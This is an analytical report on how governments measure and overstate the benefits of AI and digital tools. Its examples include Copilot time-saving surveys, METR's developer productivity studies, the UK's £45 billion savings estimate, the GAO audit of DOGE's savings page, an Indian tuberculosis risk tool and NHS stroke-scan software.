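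The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. It consulted only six colleagues without licences, and they had noticed no improvement in the work of licence holders. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so it could have missed a real gain.

Reported time savings may not lead to more output, for several reasons. For example, users may forget to subtract the time they spend checking. One user told the Department for Work and Pensions that doing the job by hand would have been better than using Copilot and then checking whether its results were relevant. The Australian Government found the same problem in its Copilot trial, which covered more than 50 agencies. Participants thought they saved around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches, but checking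 and editing cancelled some of the gain, and up to 7% said Copilot added time to their activities. Unlike the British evaluators, the Australian evaluators surveyed staff both before and after the trial, but the number of responses fell from 1,556 to 831.

The time left after checking may not go into work. About 40% of the Australian participants said they had moved time to higher-value activities. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who answered a question about their saved time said they had put it into other work tasks. Some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade used theirs for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for the person who takes it, but a government that counts those minutes as extra staff capacity overstates the capacity it has gained.

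Staff who use the time saved to do more work may still not improve a service if the delay is elsewhere. When a benefit claim waits three weeks for a doctor's letter, drafting the decision 20 minutes faster does not bring the payment forward. A tool that makes writing easier can also move work to the readers, who get more emails and longer briefings.

These losses can quickly reduce a saving of 26 minutes a day. Deducting 6 minutes for checking that the user forgot to count and 5 for tasks that nobody needed leaves 15. If a third of that goes on breaks, 10 minutes of extra work remain, or about 5 working days a year instead of 13. These deductions are invented, but real ones are not available from the cross-government trial. The Government Digital Service says it was unable to establish how people spent the time they saved.

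### How well people judge their own time savings

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measurements of that effect. They recruited 16 software developers with an average of five years' experience on large open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

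Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

The study still relied on self-reports, since the developers recorded how long each task took. But they did not have to guess how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, because the coin toss provided that comparison.

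The slowdown finding is now out of date, since it comes from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that ran the study, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Among the ten developers who had been in the first study, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

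The reason is selection bias, which affected the experiment even though it was randomised. Randomisation makes a fair comparison only among the people and tasks that enter the experiment, and only if people finish the tasks they are assigned. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were likely to be the ones where it helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

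In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work with AI (METR 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for things that would have taken a long time by hand but do not matter much, such as an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. The British diarists' "new" tasks raise the same issue, because making an unnecessary chart with AI does not save the hours it would have taken by hand.

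METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. They may have been correcting, or overcorrecting, for the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

This evidence doesn't show how much to adjust the 26-minute figure. Summarising a meeting is very different from repairing a million lines of code, and METR knows of only one study, by Becker and colleagues, that measured beliefs and results for the same people and the same quantity. But the finding does mean that a large number of satisfied users doesn't make their estimates reliable, since even 7,000 people can share the same error.

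### Better uses of surveys, and better measures

Staff surveys are still worth running. They are cheap and quick, cover many kinds of job, and can uncover problems that timing tasks would miss. The Department for Business and Trade learned from them that 22% of its diarists had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, and that neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with it than others. Users told the Government Digital Service that policy teams found Copilot weak on nuance. Only users can report whether a task felt less tiring. METR recommends asking about the value of work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

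An evaluator can measure a time saving by timing people on set tasks and having someone mark the results blind. The Department for Business and Trade did this with 11 people, but far more are needed. If the time for a task has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, randomly assigning about 100 people to use the tool and 100 to work without it gives an 80% chance of detecting a 4-minute difference. However, set tasks are artificial, and people may work differently when watched.

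Logs from everyday systems avoid both problems. A case-handling system can record when an official opened and closed a file, so nobody has to remember. The AI tool's own logs are less useful here because they count actions rather than minutes saved.

The most direct measure is the amount of finished work of acceptable quality, such as letters answered or claims decided per week. An independent check of a random sample for errors is essential. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise common measures of programmers' output without any gain in productivity, because the code gets longer or people split one job into several. The same could happen in an office that counts briefings.

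Larger decisions justify more effort to check the time savings staff report. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people, in which the reported saving was 43 minutes a day each (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). If everyone saved that much, the total would equal the working time of about 48,000 full-time employees. If deductions like those in the diary study cut it by more than half, it would be closer to 20,000. Timing a few hundred people at work would cost very little compared with the value of that difference.

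## Money saved

Multiplying the hours that staff say they saved by their hourly pay gives a figure in pounds or dollars, even if the government has not spent any less. Officials call this a saving. They use the same word for a forecast of what technology could save one day, for payments that a system blocked, and for a budget that somebody has actually cut. One formula applies to all four:

net saving = baseline cost − actual cost − cost of the system − cost of correcting its errors

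The baseline cost is what the service would have cost over the same period without the system. The actual cost is what the service did cost, excluding the last two items to avoid counting them twice. Both costs have to be for an equal service, because an office that answers half as many letters will cost less to run without being more efficient.

| Claim | What it usually reports | What it usually omits |
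|---|---|---|
| Forecast of potential | How far costs could fall | The actual cost, which nobody knows yet, and often the cost of the system and its errors |
| Staff time priced at wages | Hours saved × hourly pay | The actual cost (the pay bill may not have changed) and the cost of the system |
| Payments stopped | Value of the payments blocked | The baseline (older checks would have caught some of them) and the cost of errors |
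| Budget cut | Fall in spending or in a contract's value | The baseline (spending might have fallen anyway) and costs that moved elsewhere |

A hypothetical benefits office spends £10 million a year. Consultants estimate that software could do 30% of its work, a potential saving of £3 million. The office buys an AI system, and staff say it saves them 12% of their time, worth £1.2 million at their wages. Annual running costs then fall by £1 million to £9 million, excluding £500,000 for the system and £200,000 for correcting its mistakes. But the number of claims was already falling, and the office would have spent only £9.8 million without the system. The net saving in millions is 9.8 − 9.0 − 0.5 − 0.2, or £100,000. An official who quoted £3 million, £1.2 million or £1 million would overstate the saving, even with all the underlying facts right.

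### The £45 billion estimate

Britain's best-known figure for digital savings is a forecast. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that fully digitising public sector services would bring over £45 billion a year in "savings and productivity benefits", or 4% to 7% of public spending. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called this "a £45bn jackpot".

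A minister listed the savings expected from each of the estimate's three parts in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025): £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online, and £6 billion from reducing fraud through digital checks. The first part makes up most of the total. Analysts examined 350,000 roles using civil service data, estimated the savings from automating routine tasks or helping staff with them, and scaled the result up to the whole public sector workforce, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

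The estimated saving depends heavily on how much work counts as routine. The department put the share at 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, and 48% for executive officers, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, which draws on documents that POLITICO obtained under freedom of information law. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said at a hearing that the department had told her committee it assumed software could do 100% of that routine work (*Oral evidence*, 2025). If software could do only half of it, and the saving shrank in proportion, the £36 billion would become £18 billion.

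The scaling is just as uncertain. About six million people work in the British public sector, so each role the analysts examined stands for about 17. Civil servants mostly do office work, while many of the others are nurses, teachers and police officers. A nurse's routine work includes changing dressings, which an AI assistant can't do. Computer Weekly reports that the original analysis also covered the NHS and the police, which would make the extrapolation better supported, but the ministers' answers mention only civil service data.

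The government gives a range of £36 billion to £72 billion and describes the lower figure as cautious. Adding the other two parts brings the total to between £46 billion and £82 billion. Those totals are 4% and 7% of about £1.15 trillion, which probably explains the percentages in the review. But if both ends of the range assume that software can do all routine work, the true figure could be well below the lower end.

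The £45 billion estimate covers only one part of the formula, the gap between baseline and actual cost. According to Computer Weekly, the government gave no date for achieving the savings and had not yet worked out with departments what the projects would cost. It has also declined to say how much of the sum is cashable, meaning it would let the government spend less, and how much is better service for the same money. In April 2025 a minister said "a sizable proportion" was cashable. In May, according to Parallel Parliament, the government refused a request for the breakdown and said the estimate was meant "to highlight the value at stake".

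Savings that have already happened can be split into cashable and non-cashable. An official told a House of Commons committee that auditors had checked £4.4 billion of government savings in 2021–22, of which £3.4 billion was cashable.

Whether £45 billion is plausible depends on whether it means cashable savings or better services. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Onwurah's committee that most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure, so cashable savings on that scale would need large cuts to staff or investment. He thought service improvements worth £45 billion were more achievable. He also considered the efficiency plans that departments published in 2025, which total £8 billion or £9 billion, much more reasonable than the £45 billion estimate. About three-quarters of those plans mention AI, though he found them vague about where the savings would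 come from. In the near term, he hoped for more basic improvements, such as working wi-fi and laptops that don't take half an hour to start.

Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, defended the method as "perfectly good" but called the result "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains at first, followed by a long tail of projects that might take a year and a half to save 1%. The program's cost is unknown, but this pattern would make the last few billions of savings much more expensive to get than the first.

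The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, did not include the £45 billion. Asked why, a Treasury minister replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Departments instead have to find savings of at least 5% by 2028–29. The Treasury also said it had made no central assessment of what AI would cost and save in each public service.

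A rough estimate of potential savings can help a government decide where to look for them, and the review's wording ("could be achieved") was accurate. The problem was that ministers used the estimate as a promise. *Rewiring the state*, a June 2026 report by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, names hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gives the "supposed" £45 billion saving as its example. It argues that such projections damage the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants and teach them that over-optimism is rewarded.

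The same MPs complained that poor data on digital spending made it impossible to hold anyone to account. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government said it could not publish what departments spend on digital projects each year because its financial systems do not allow it. The government said it would consider how to improve this "over time". Without those figures, nobody can fill in the third term of the formula, the cost of the systems, for the government as a whole.

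### Staff time priced at wages

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had asked about costs three months before the June report. In a letter to the civil service's chief operating officer, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), its chair called the Copilot trial's 26 minutes a day "curiously specific". His bigger question was how saved time would become a benefit to the public sector, and whether that benefit would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered on 23 March. The chair's letter did not mention the £45 billion, but his question applies to most of it, because £36 billion is also the value of work that staff would no longer have to do.

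A software licence can be worth buying even if it saves very little time. Suppose a licence and training cost £300 a year and an hour of an official's time costs £25. The licence pays for itself if the official gains 12 useful hours a year, or about three minutes per working day. Even after the heavy deductions in the Department for Business and Trade's diary study, the saving would be well above that, as long as people put the time to good use.

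Saving money is harder than saving time. The Government Digital Service estimates that Copilot saves each user 13 days a year, which adds up to one full-time post in a team of 18. The department saves that salary only if a manager leaves a post empty, and the other 17 people must then do its work in the odd half-hours that Copilot has freed. If nobody leaves and nobody works less overtime, the pay bill stays the same and the licences increase the department's spending.

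That can still be a good use of public money. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, says AI tools that remove sensitive details from video and audio have already saved police officers significant time. If every force used them, they could save over 11,000 days a month, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026). At 230 working days a year, that is the time of about 570 officers. The public would probably rather have those officers investigate crimes than save the cost of their salaries, so the benefit would be more policing rather than a smaller police budget. Valuing the days at officers' wages is a reasonable way to compare this tool with other uses of the money, as long as nobody subtracts the total from next year's budget.

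Davies also asked who was checking that Copilot licences raise productivity enough to justify their cost. He said managers often lack information on what each activity costs. Without it, they can't estimate the baseline needed to measure a saving.

### Payments stopped

Savings from stopping fraudulent payments look more solid than savings in staff time, because the money stays in the government's account. In October 2024 the US Treasury announced that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments over the previous fiscal year, up from $652.7 million the year before. The announcement's title mentioned machine learning, but the Treasury credited it with only $1 billion of the total, for finding check fraud faster. Another $2.5 billion came from identifying and prioritising high-risk transactions, $500 million from wider risk-based screening and $180 million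 from changes to payment schedules.

The $1 billion was money recovered, which is a firmer figure than money "prevented". Even so, investigators would probably have recovered some of it with their older methods, and that amount is the baseline. The baseline for a blocked payment is harder to establish, because an older rule might have caught the payment, a bank might have refused it, or the government might have recovered the money later. The announcement compared the total only with the previous year's, and the increase could also have come from there being more fraud to find or from the Treasury screening more payments. The Treasury gave no figure for legitimate payments that its checks had held up.

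That missing figure, the number of legitimate payments stopped, can be large even when a tool is accurate. Suppose an agency makes a million payments of £500, of which 1% are fraudulent. An AI tool flags 90% of the 10,000 fraudulent payments and only 2% of the 990,000 legitimate ones. It stops 9,000 fraudulent payments and 19,800 legitimate ones.

| Step (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of all payments stopped | £14.4 million |
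| Value of the fraudulent ones | £4.5 million |
| Left after removing the third that older checks would have caught | £3.0 million |
| Left after paying £0.5 million for the tool | £2.5 million |
| Left after spending £40 to clear each legitimate payment | £1.7 million |

The tool is worth having on these numbers, but a press release that counted all the stopped payments as savings would overstate the net saving more than eightfold. It would also leave out the 19,800 people who had to wait for money they were owed.

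The last step in the table assumes that the agency finds and corrects every mistake. If some people never complain, the agency keeps their money and spends nothing on correcting the error, so the formula gives a larger saving. The harder it is to appeal, the larger that saving becomes. Gareth Davies said that when the British tax authority matched data to reduce fraud and error in child benefit, "lots of innocent people were dragged into the net unnecessarily". He did not describe that system as AI.

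### Fingerprint checks on food rations in Jharkhand

A randomised study in the Indian state of Jharkhand measured both the theft that a new identity check prevented and the benefits that eligible people lost. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar describe it in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). The state sells subsidised grain to poor households through ration shops, and it began requiring customers to prove their identity biometrically, usually with a fingerprint. The check was not AI, but it had the same purpose as an AI fraud tool and could make the same two mistakes, accepting a claim it should refuse or refusing one it should accept.

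An experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries used a lottery to decide which areas got fingerprint checks first. On their own, the checks did not reduce leakage, the part of the program's spending that never reaches the people it is meant for. A fingerprint can show that the right customer came to the shop, but not that the shopkeeper handed over the full ration. With the checks, the average beneficiary also had to spend slightly more money, time and effort to collect rations. Beneficiaries who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less.

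The state later began using the records from these checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage then fell sharply, but beneficiaries also received significantly less. The evidence for this second stage is weaker, because it rests more on the timing of the changes than on the original lottery.

The second stage would have looked best in the accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending falls by 100 rupees per household, of which 70 is grain that shopkeepers used to steal and 30 is food that eligible families no longer get. The budget shows a saving of 100 rupees, but the state has saved 70 and taken 30 from people entitled to it, so the baseline and the actual cost cover different services. The economists could tell reduced theft from lost benefits because they asked households what they had received and compared the answers with what the government had sent out.

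An agency with an AI fraud tool could similarly draw a random sample of stopped payments, investigate each one fully whether or not the person complained, and publish the share that turned out to be legitimate. It could also investigate a random sample of payments the tool let through to estimate how much fraud the tool misses. Checking both samples would cost far less than investigating every case, and the first sample would catch the kind of harm that the Jharkhand budget figures would have hidden.

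### How auditors tested the DOGE savings page

Somebody has to check a government's claim that it has cut spending. The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up in January 2025, published a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which listed contracts, grants and leases it said had ended. By July 2026, DOGE claimed $110 billion in savings from them. These were not AI savings, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tested them with methods that would also work for AI savings. It published the results in August as *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

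GAO's auditors first tried to find each item in the government's databases. More than a quarter of the 13,476 contracts on the page had no contract number, including all those at the foreign aid agency USAID. GAO had downloaded the USAID numbers before they disappeared from the page, and it matched contracts covering 88% of the claimed contract savings.

GAO then checked whether the contracts had ended. DOGE listed all of them as terminated, but contracts that the databases showed as fully or partly terminated accounted for only 43% of the claimed savings. Contracts with no termination on record accounted for $27.4 billion of the $61 billion. Officials told GAO that several thousand USAID contracts had never been updated in the database, so these figures may slightly overstate the problem.

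The auditors then recalculated DOGE's savings. DOGE said it had taken each contract's maximum value, including optional extensions, and subtracted the money already committed. GAO could reproduce only 27.5% of the contract savings this way. Another $12.7 billion matched a different calculation, and GAO could not work out how DOGE had calculated a further $24.3 billion. The stated method also inflates savings by setting the formula's baseline too high, because a contract's maximum value is what the government could spend, which may be much more than it would have spent. The method ignored the cost of settling with contractors after terminating their contracts.

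Finally, GAO examined 21 contracts at two departments in detail, reading the paperwork and interviewing officials.

| Contract | Saving DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| IT support for over 700 military medical facilities | $1.7 billion | No termination, no reduction and no money withdrawn |
| Air Force IT modernisation | $4 billion | Maximum value cut by $3.75 billion, but officials could raise it again |
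| Financial systems for a defence agency | Over $28 million | A new $27.4 million contract with the same company for the same work |
| Public health registry | $14.7 million | $141,489 left over when the contract closed |
| Medical support for COVID-19 testing | None | About $50 million withdrawn |

In the first case, defence officials had persuaded DOGE to keep the contract, but the claimed saving stayed on the page. In the third, the cost had moved elsewhere, which is why an auditor has to look beyond the contract itself. An AI system that lets one office cut staff could produce the same false saving if another office hires people to deal with the system's mistakes. In the last case, DOGE claimed too little, listing no saving for a contract from which the government did get money back.

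GAO counted $77.8 million in withdrawn funds across the 21 contracts. It treated reductions in a contract's maximum value separately, as potential "cost avoidance", because the government might still spend the money later. The 21 contracts were not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of the whole $61 billion was real.

GAO did not have enough information to verify DOGE's calculations for 96% of the $49 billion in claimed grant savings. Some or even most of those savings may be real, but nobody outside DOGE can tell, and DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions.

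The list of office leases, the smallest part of the page, contained the clearest baseline error. Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already being terminated when DOGE was created, so the government would have saved that money anyway. The headline total for leases was also wrong. It was $113 million, but the individual entries added up to $53.5 million. GAO recommended that the page prominently display the known problems with its data, and still lists that recommendation as open.

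## Before-and-after comparisons

A disease can decline without a government program, just as some of the office leases on DOGE's page were ending anyway. A before-and-after comparison, the method that made the child development program look successful, would count the whole decline as the program's effect. India's claim that AI cut adverse tuberculosis (TB) outcomes by 27% appears to rest on such a comparison, though the government has not explained how it calculated the figure.

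### How the tuberculosis tool works

Curing ordinary tuberculosis takes about six months of drug treatment. Patients who stop early can infect other people and develop strains that resist the drugs. Health workers don't have time to monitor every patient closely, so Wadhwani AI, an Indian institute that works with the government's TB program, built a tool to pick out the patients most likely to do badly.

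*Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale* (Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the tool. When a patient starts treatment, the tool uses details such as age, other illnesses and test results from Ni-kshay, the national TB register, to score the patient's risk of "loss to follow-up", meaning a break in treatment of at least 30 days. Health workers can usually give extra attention to about one patient in five, so the tool flags the 20% with the highest scores.

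The researchers tested this version on 325,190 patients who started treatment in the second half of 2020. The fifth of patients it flagged included about 61% of those who were later lost to follow-up. A random fifth would have included 20%, and the best of the simple rules that health workers sometimes use would have found 33%. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the result as a "potential impact on 5587 lives", but that is roughly the number of flagged patients who later stopped treatment. The researchers did not test how many of these patients a visit would have kept in treatment.

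A later version also predicts deaths. According to Wadhwani AI's *How AI is helping health workers bridge the follow-up gap*, staff in districts such as Panchkula, in Haryana, see a list of flagged patients in an app and phone or visit them. High-risk patients also get a monthly food kit with flour, beans and protein powder. If those patients do better, the food may be part of the reason, and a district could hand out food without any AI.

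### The wording of the 27% claim

In March 2025 the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare gave the 27% figure in one sentence of a written answer to parliament. It did not give a starting rate, a period, a place or a comparison group.

In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau changed "reported after deployment" to "have resulted in", though its only source for the number was the same 2025 answer from the ministry. It also wrote that the decline followed "nationwide deployment", which the ministry had not said. Another passage credits the decline jointly to the TB tools, a program that screens diabetics for eye disease, and software that scans the news for outbreaks. The bureau repeated the "nationwide" claim in *India Speeding Towards TB Elimination* in March 2026, again citing the 2025 answer. But a Wadhwani AI web page with data from July 2025 lists 15 states and territories and describes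 the tool's integration into the national register as still under way.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study behind the 27% figure. Like the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, the treatment-outcome studies described in the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* test how well models predict outcomes.

The missing starting rate matters because a 27% decline could be a large change or a small one. Wadhwani AI quotes national rates of 2.6% for loss to follow-up and 4.2% for deaths, or 6.8% together. A 27% decline from 6.8% would bring the rate to about 5%, a drop of fewer than two patients in every hundred. Across the 2.5 million patients India treats each year, that would still mean about 46,000 fewer people lost to follow-up or dying.

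### The developer's figure of 20%

Wadhwani AI also reports that the tool flagged nearly 35,000 of 147,000 enrolled patients, that this led to over 22,000 "targeted interventions", and that patients who received follow-up "showed a 20% reduction in adverse outcomes". It does not say what it compared these patients with. They may have been compared with flagged patients who received no follow-up, or with patients treated before the tool was introduced.

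The 20% and the 27% are hard to reconcile. Suppose each intervention went to a different patient, so that health workers followed up 63% of those flagged. Suppose also that the flagged group had 61% of all adverse outcomes, as in the 2020 test. Cutting adverse outcomes by 20% among the patients followed up would then cut the total by 0.20 × 0.63 × 0.61, or about 8%. Even if the tool had flagged every patient who was going to have an adverse outcome, the total would fall by only 13%. The 27% might be true of a smaller group, such as flagged patients in one state, but then it is not a nationwide decline.

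The 20% could also appear if follow-up had no effect. In this invented example, 7,650 of the 35,000 flagged patients will die or abandon treatment whatever anybody does. Some of them die or move away in the first few weeks, before a health worker can reach them.

| Flagged patients (invented outcomes) | Number | Adverse outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by a health worker | 22,000 | 4,400 | 20% |
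| Not reached | 13,000 | 3,250 | 25% |
| All flagged | 35,000 | 7,650 | 21.9% |

The rate of bad outcomes is a fifth lower among patients who were reached than among the others, so there appears to be a "20% reduction". A very small number of early deaths and departures can produce this difference. Of the 22,000 patients health workers reached, about 4,400 went on to do badly. If the workers had reached the same number at random, about 4,800 would have. The whole effect therefore comes from about 400 people, just over 1% of those flagged.

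Early losses like these occur in Indian TB data. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (2019), a study of patients in Mumbai, used the first weeks of treatment to predict how it would end. The researchers had to leave out anyone who died or dropped out during those weeks.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction if health workers visit the sickest patients first. Evaluators would avoid both problems by comparing all flagged patients, whether or not health workers reached them, with similar patients in places without the tool. For the same reason, the child development trial counted families who left early.

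### Other explanations for the decline

Adverse outcomes were already becoming less common before the tool was widely used. *Is a differentiated care model needed for patients with TB?*, a study of patients in two southern states, cites a national rate of 9.3% from the 2019 India TB report. The later rates that Wadhwani AI quotes add up to 6.8%, which is 27% lower. The true fall was smaller, because the 9.3% includes failed treatment and the 6.8% does not. If including failed treatment added one percentage point to the later rate, the fall would be 16%. The tool was only at the pilot stage in 2022, so it probably contributed little to the fall.

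Rates can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. In the data that Kulkarni and colleagues used, loss to follow-up fell from 3.42% in the earlier part of 2020 to 2.78% in the last six months, a drop they attribute to the burden of COVID-19 on the health system. A government that introduced a tool that July could have credited it with a 19% decline even if the tool had no effect. Evaluators can check for this by plotting the rate from several years before the launch to see whether it fell faster afterwards, and whether it did so only in states with the tool.

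According to the Press Information Bureau, deaths from TB in India fell by 28% between 2015 and 2024. But new cases fell by 21% over the same period, so if both figures are rates per head of population, deaths per new case fell by only about 9%.

The government was also helping TB patients in other ways. It has paid them a monthly nutrition allowance since 2018, which it later doubled to 1,000 rupees. Volunteers had given out over 4.5 million food baskets by November 2025. These measures reached patients across the country, but the tool reached only some states, so comparing states with and without it would help separate its effect from theirs.

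A new drug regimen for resistant TB can't account for much of the decline. Just over 15,000 patients have started it. Even if half of them would otherwise have had adverse outcomes and the drugs prevented every one, that would be about 7,500 prevented, compared with about 170,000 expected in a single year at a rate of 6.8%.

The mix of patients may also have changed. Screening campaigns find people earlier in their illness, when they are more likely to recover. Suppose a district has 100 patients, seven of whom will do badly, and screening adds 15 mild cases with a 1% risk each. The rate of bad outcomes falls from 7% to about 6.2%, a decline of 11%, even though none of the original patients does any better. India's largest recent campaign has found 900,000 people with TB but no symptoms, but it began in December 2024, so most of the patients it found were still on treatment when the ministry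 reported the 27%. Earlier screening could still have lowered the rate this way, and an evaluator can check by comparing patients who were equally ill at diagnosis.

Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If 100 districts each treat 1,000 patients a year and all have the same underlying rate of adverse outcomes, 7%, the ten worst districts in any year will average about 8.4% by luck alone. If the government gives the tool to those ten, they will average about 7% the next year, a decline of 17%, even if nobody uses it. The effect arises only if officials choose places because of recent bad results, and the government has not said how it chose the places that received the tool. Using several earlier years as the baseline, instead of the year that prompted action, removes most of the effect.

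Finally, some outcomes may be missing. Treatment lasts six months, so a patient in her third month has had only half the usual time to drop out. Counting her as a success would make the most recent group look better than earlier ones. Closer follow-up could have the opposite effect, because health workers who visit more homes will learn of deaths that would otherwise go unrecorded. An evaluator should follow both groups for the same length of time and publish the share of patients whose outcome is unknown.

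The ministry could make most of these checks with the Ni-kshay register. If it published monthly outcome rates for each state, along with the date the tool arrived there, outsiders could make several of them too.

### Britain's claim about stroke recoveries

The British government makes a similar claim about AI that reads brain scans, but this one can be compared with published studies. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Interpreting brain scans with AI to improve outcomes for stroke patients* credits the software with cutting the time to treatment by over an hour, "leading to a threefold increase" in patients who recover with little or no disability, from 16% to 48%. In December 2022, Medical Xpress' *AI-powered technology sees big improvements in UK stroke treatment* linked the same figures to an early analysis of more than 111,000 suspected stroke patients.

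The tripling appears to come from 40 patients at one English hospital. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*, studied e-Stroke, a Brainomix program that looks for signs of a blocked artery in the brain. The hospital did not offer thrombectomy, a procedure in which a specialist removes the clot, so it had to send patients who needed one elsewhere. After it introduced the software, the average time between a patient's arrival and departure fell from 141 minutes to 79. Science in Parliament's *Transforming Stroke Care with AI* (2024) gives almost the same times alongside the tripling from 16%.

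Three of the 19 patients treated before the software arrived were independent after three months, compared with 10 of the 21 treated afterwards. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). If one of those 10 patients had not been independent, the p-value would have been about 0.09. A comparison using the full disability scale, instead of a single cut-off, gave a p-value of 0.06. Nagaratnam and colleagues urged caution because the sample was small.

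All 40 patients had a thrombectomy. They were about 2.5% of the 1,631 people the hospital admitted with strokes over the two periods, so the government's phrase "stroke patients" is far too broad. The government's page also says that the technology improves care for around 80,000 patients a year. A rise from 16% to 48% would mean 25,600 extra recoveries if it applied to all of them, but fewer than 1,200 if it applied only to the 4.6% who would have a thrombectomy at a recent rate for hospitals with the software.

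Several of the rival explanations for India's figure also apply here. The hospital introduced the software on 1 March 2020, just as the pandemic began and specialists started making some decisions remotely, using images sent by WhatsApp. Nagaratnam and colleagues argue that the pandemic probably slowed stroke care, which would make the improvement more impressive. But part of the time saved came after the other hospital had accepted the patient, when doctors had already used the scan. That wait fell by 13 minutes, perhaps because ambulance crews had not yet left. The earlier patients also had slightly more severe strokes, although they were younger.

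The 16% may have been low by chance. Westwood, Ramaekers and colleagues (2023), in *Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for analysing CT brain scans*, reviewed the evidence for NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use. They had data from six specialist thrombectomy centres, covering the periods before and after each got the software. Among patients with a recorded outcome at six months, 95 of 213 (45%) were independent before and 57 of 127 (45%) after. The small hospital's 48% is close to these rates, so its earlier 16% is the unusual figure. The comparison with the specialist centres is imperfect, because patients who have to change hospitals wait longer for treatment and may do worse.

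Missing outcomes make the six-centre result weak evidence too. The centres had no six-month record for 68% of patients in the earlier period and 80.5% in the later one. Counting every patient without a record as a poor recovery changes the result from "no change" to a fall in good recoveries, from 14.3% of patients to 8.7%. Westwood and colleagues advise "extreme caution" with all of these comparisons.

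### The larger stroke study

*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, used national records from 107 hospitals. Brainomix employs several researchers on both studies, though an outside evaluation body and independent clinicians did the analysis for the larger one. The table compares the two studies' findings on recovery.

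| | One-hospital study (2024) | National study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 who had a thrombectomy | 28,670 with a stroke caused by a blockage, at 26 hospitals |
| Measure of recovery | Independent after three months | Independent when leaving hospital |
| Comparison | Patients treated before the software arrived | Patients at the same hospitals whose scans doctors read without it |
| Without the software | 16% | 45.6% |
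| With the software | 48% | 47.1% |

The two studies are compatible because most of the patients in the larger one never needed a thrombectomy. But the larger study fits the government's wording much more closely, and it found a difference of 1.5 percentage points rather than 32. The proportion of patients who died in hospital was 10.5% both with and without the software.

Its main finding was that the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals that got the software for the study. The share also rose at the other 81 hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the software too much credit. If the share at the 26 hospitals had grown at the same rate as at the others, it would have reached about 3.7%. The remaining 0.9 percentage points could be due to the software, other differences between the two groups of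 hospitals, or both.

That could be an underestimate, because many of the other hospitals bought similar software during the study. Five of the 81 were using such software by the end of the first period, and 56 by the end of the second. NHS England's *'Life-changing' AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) still calls the 81 "hospitals not using the technology".

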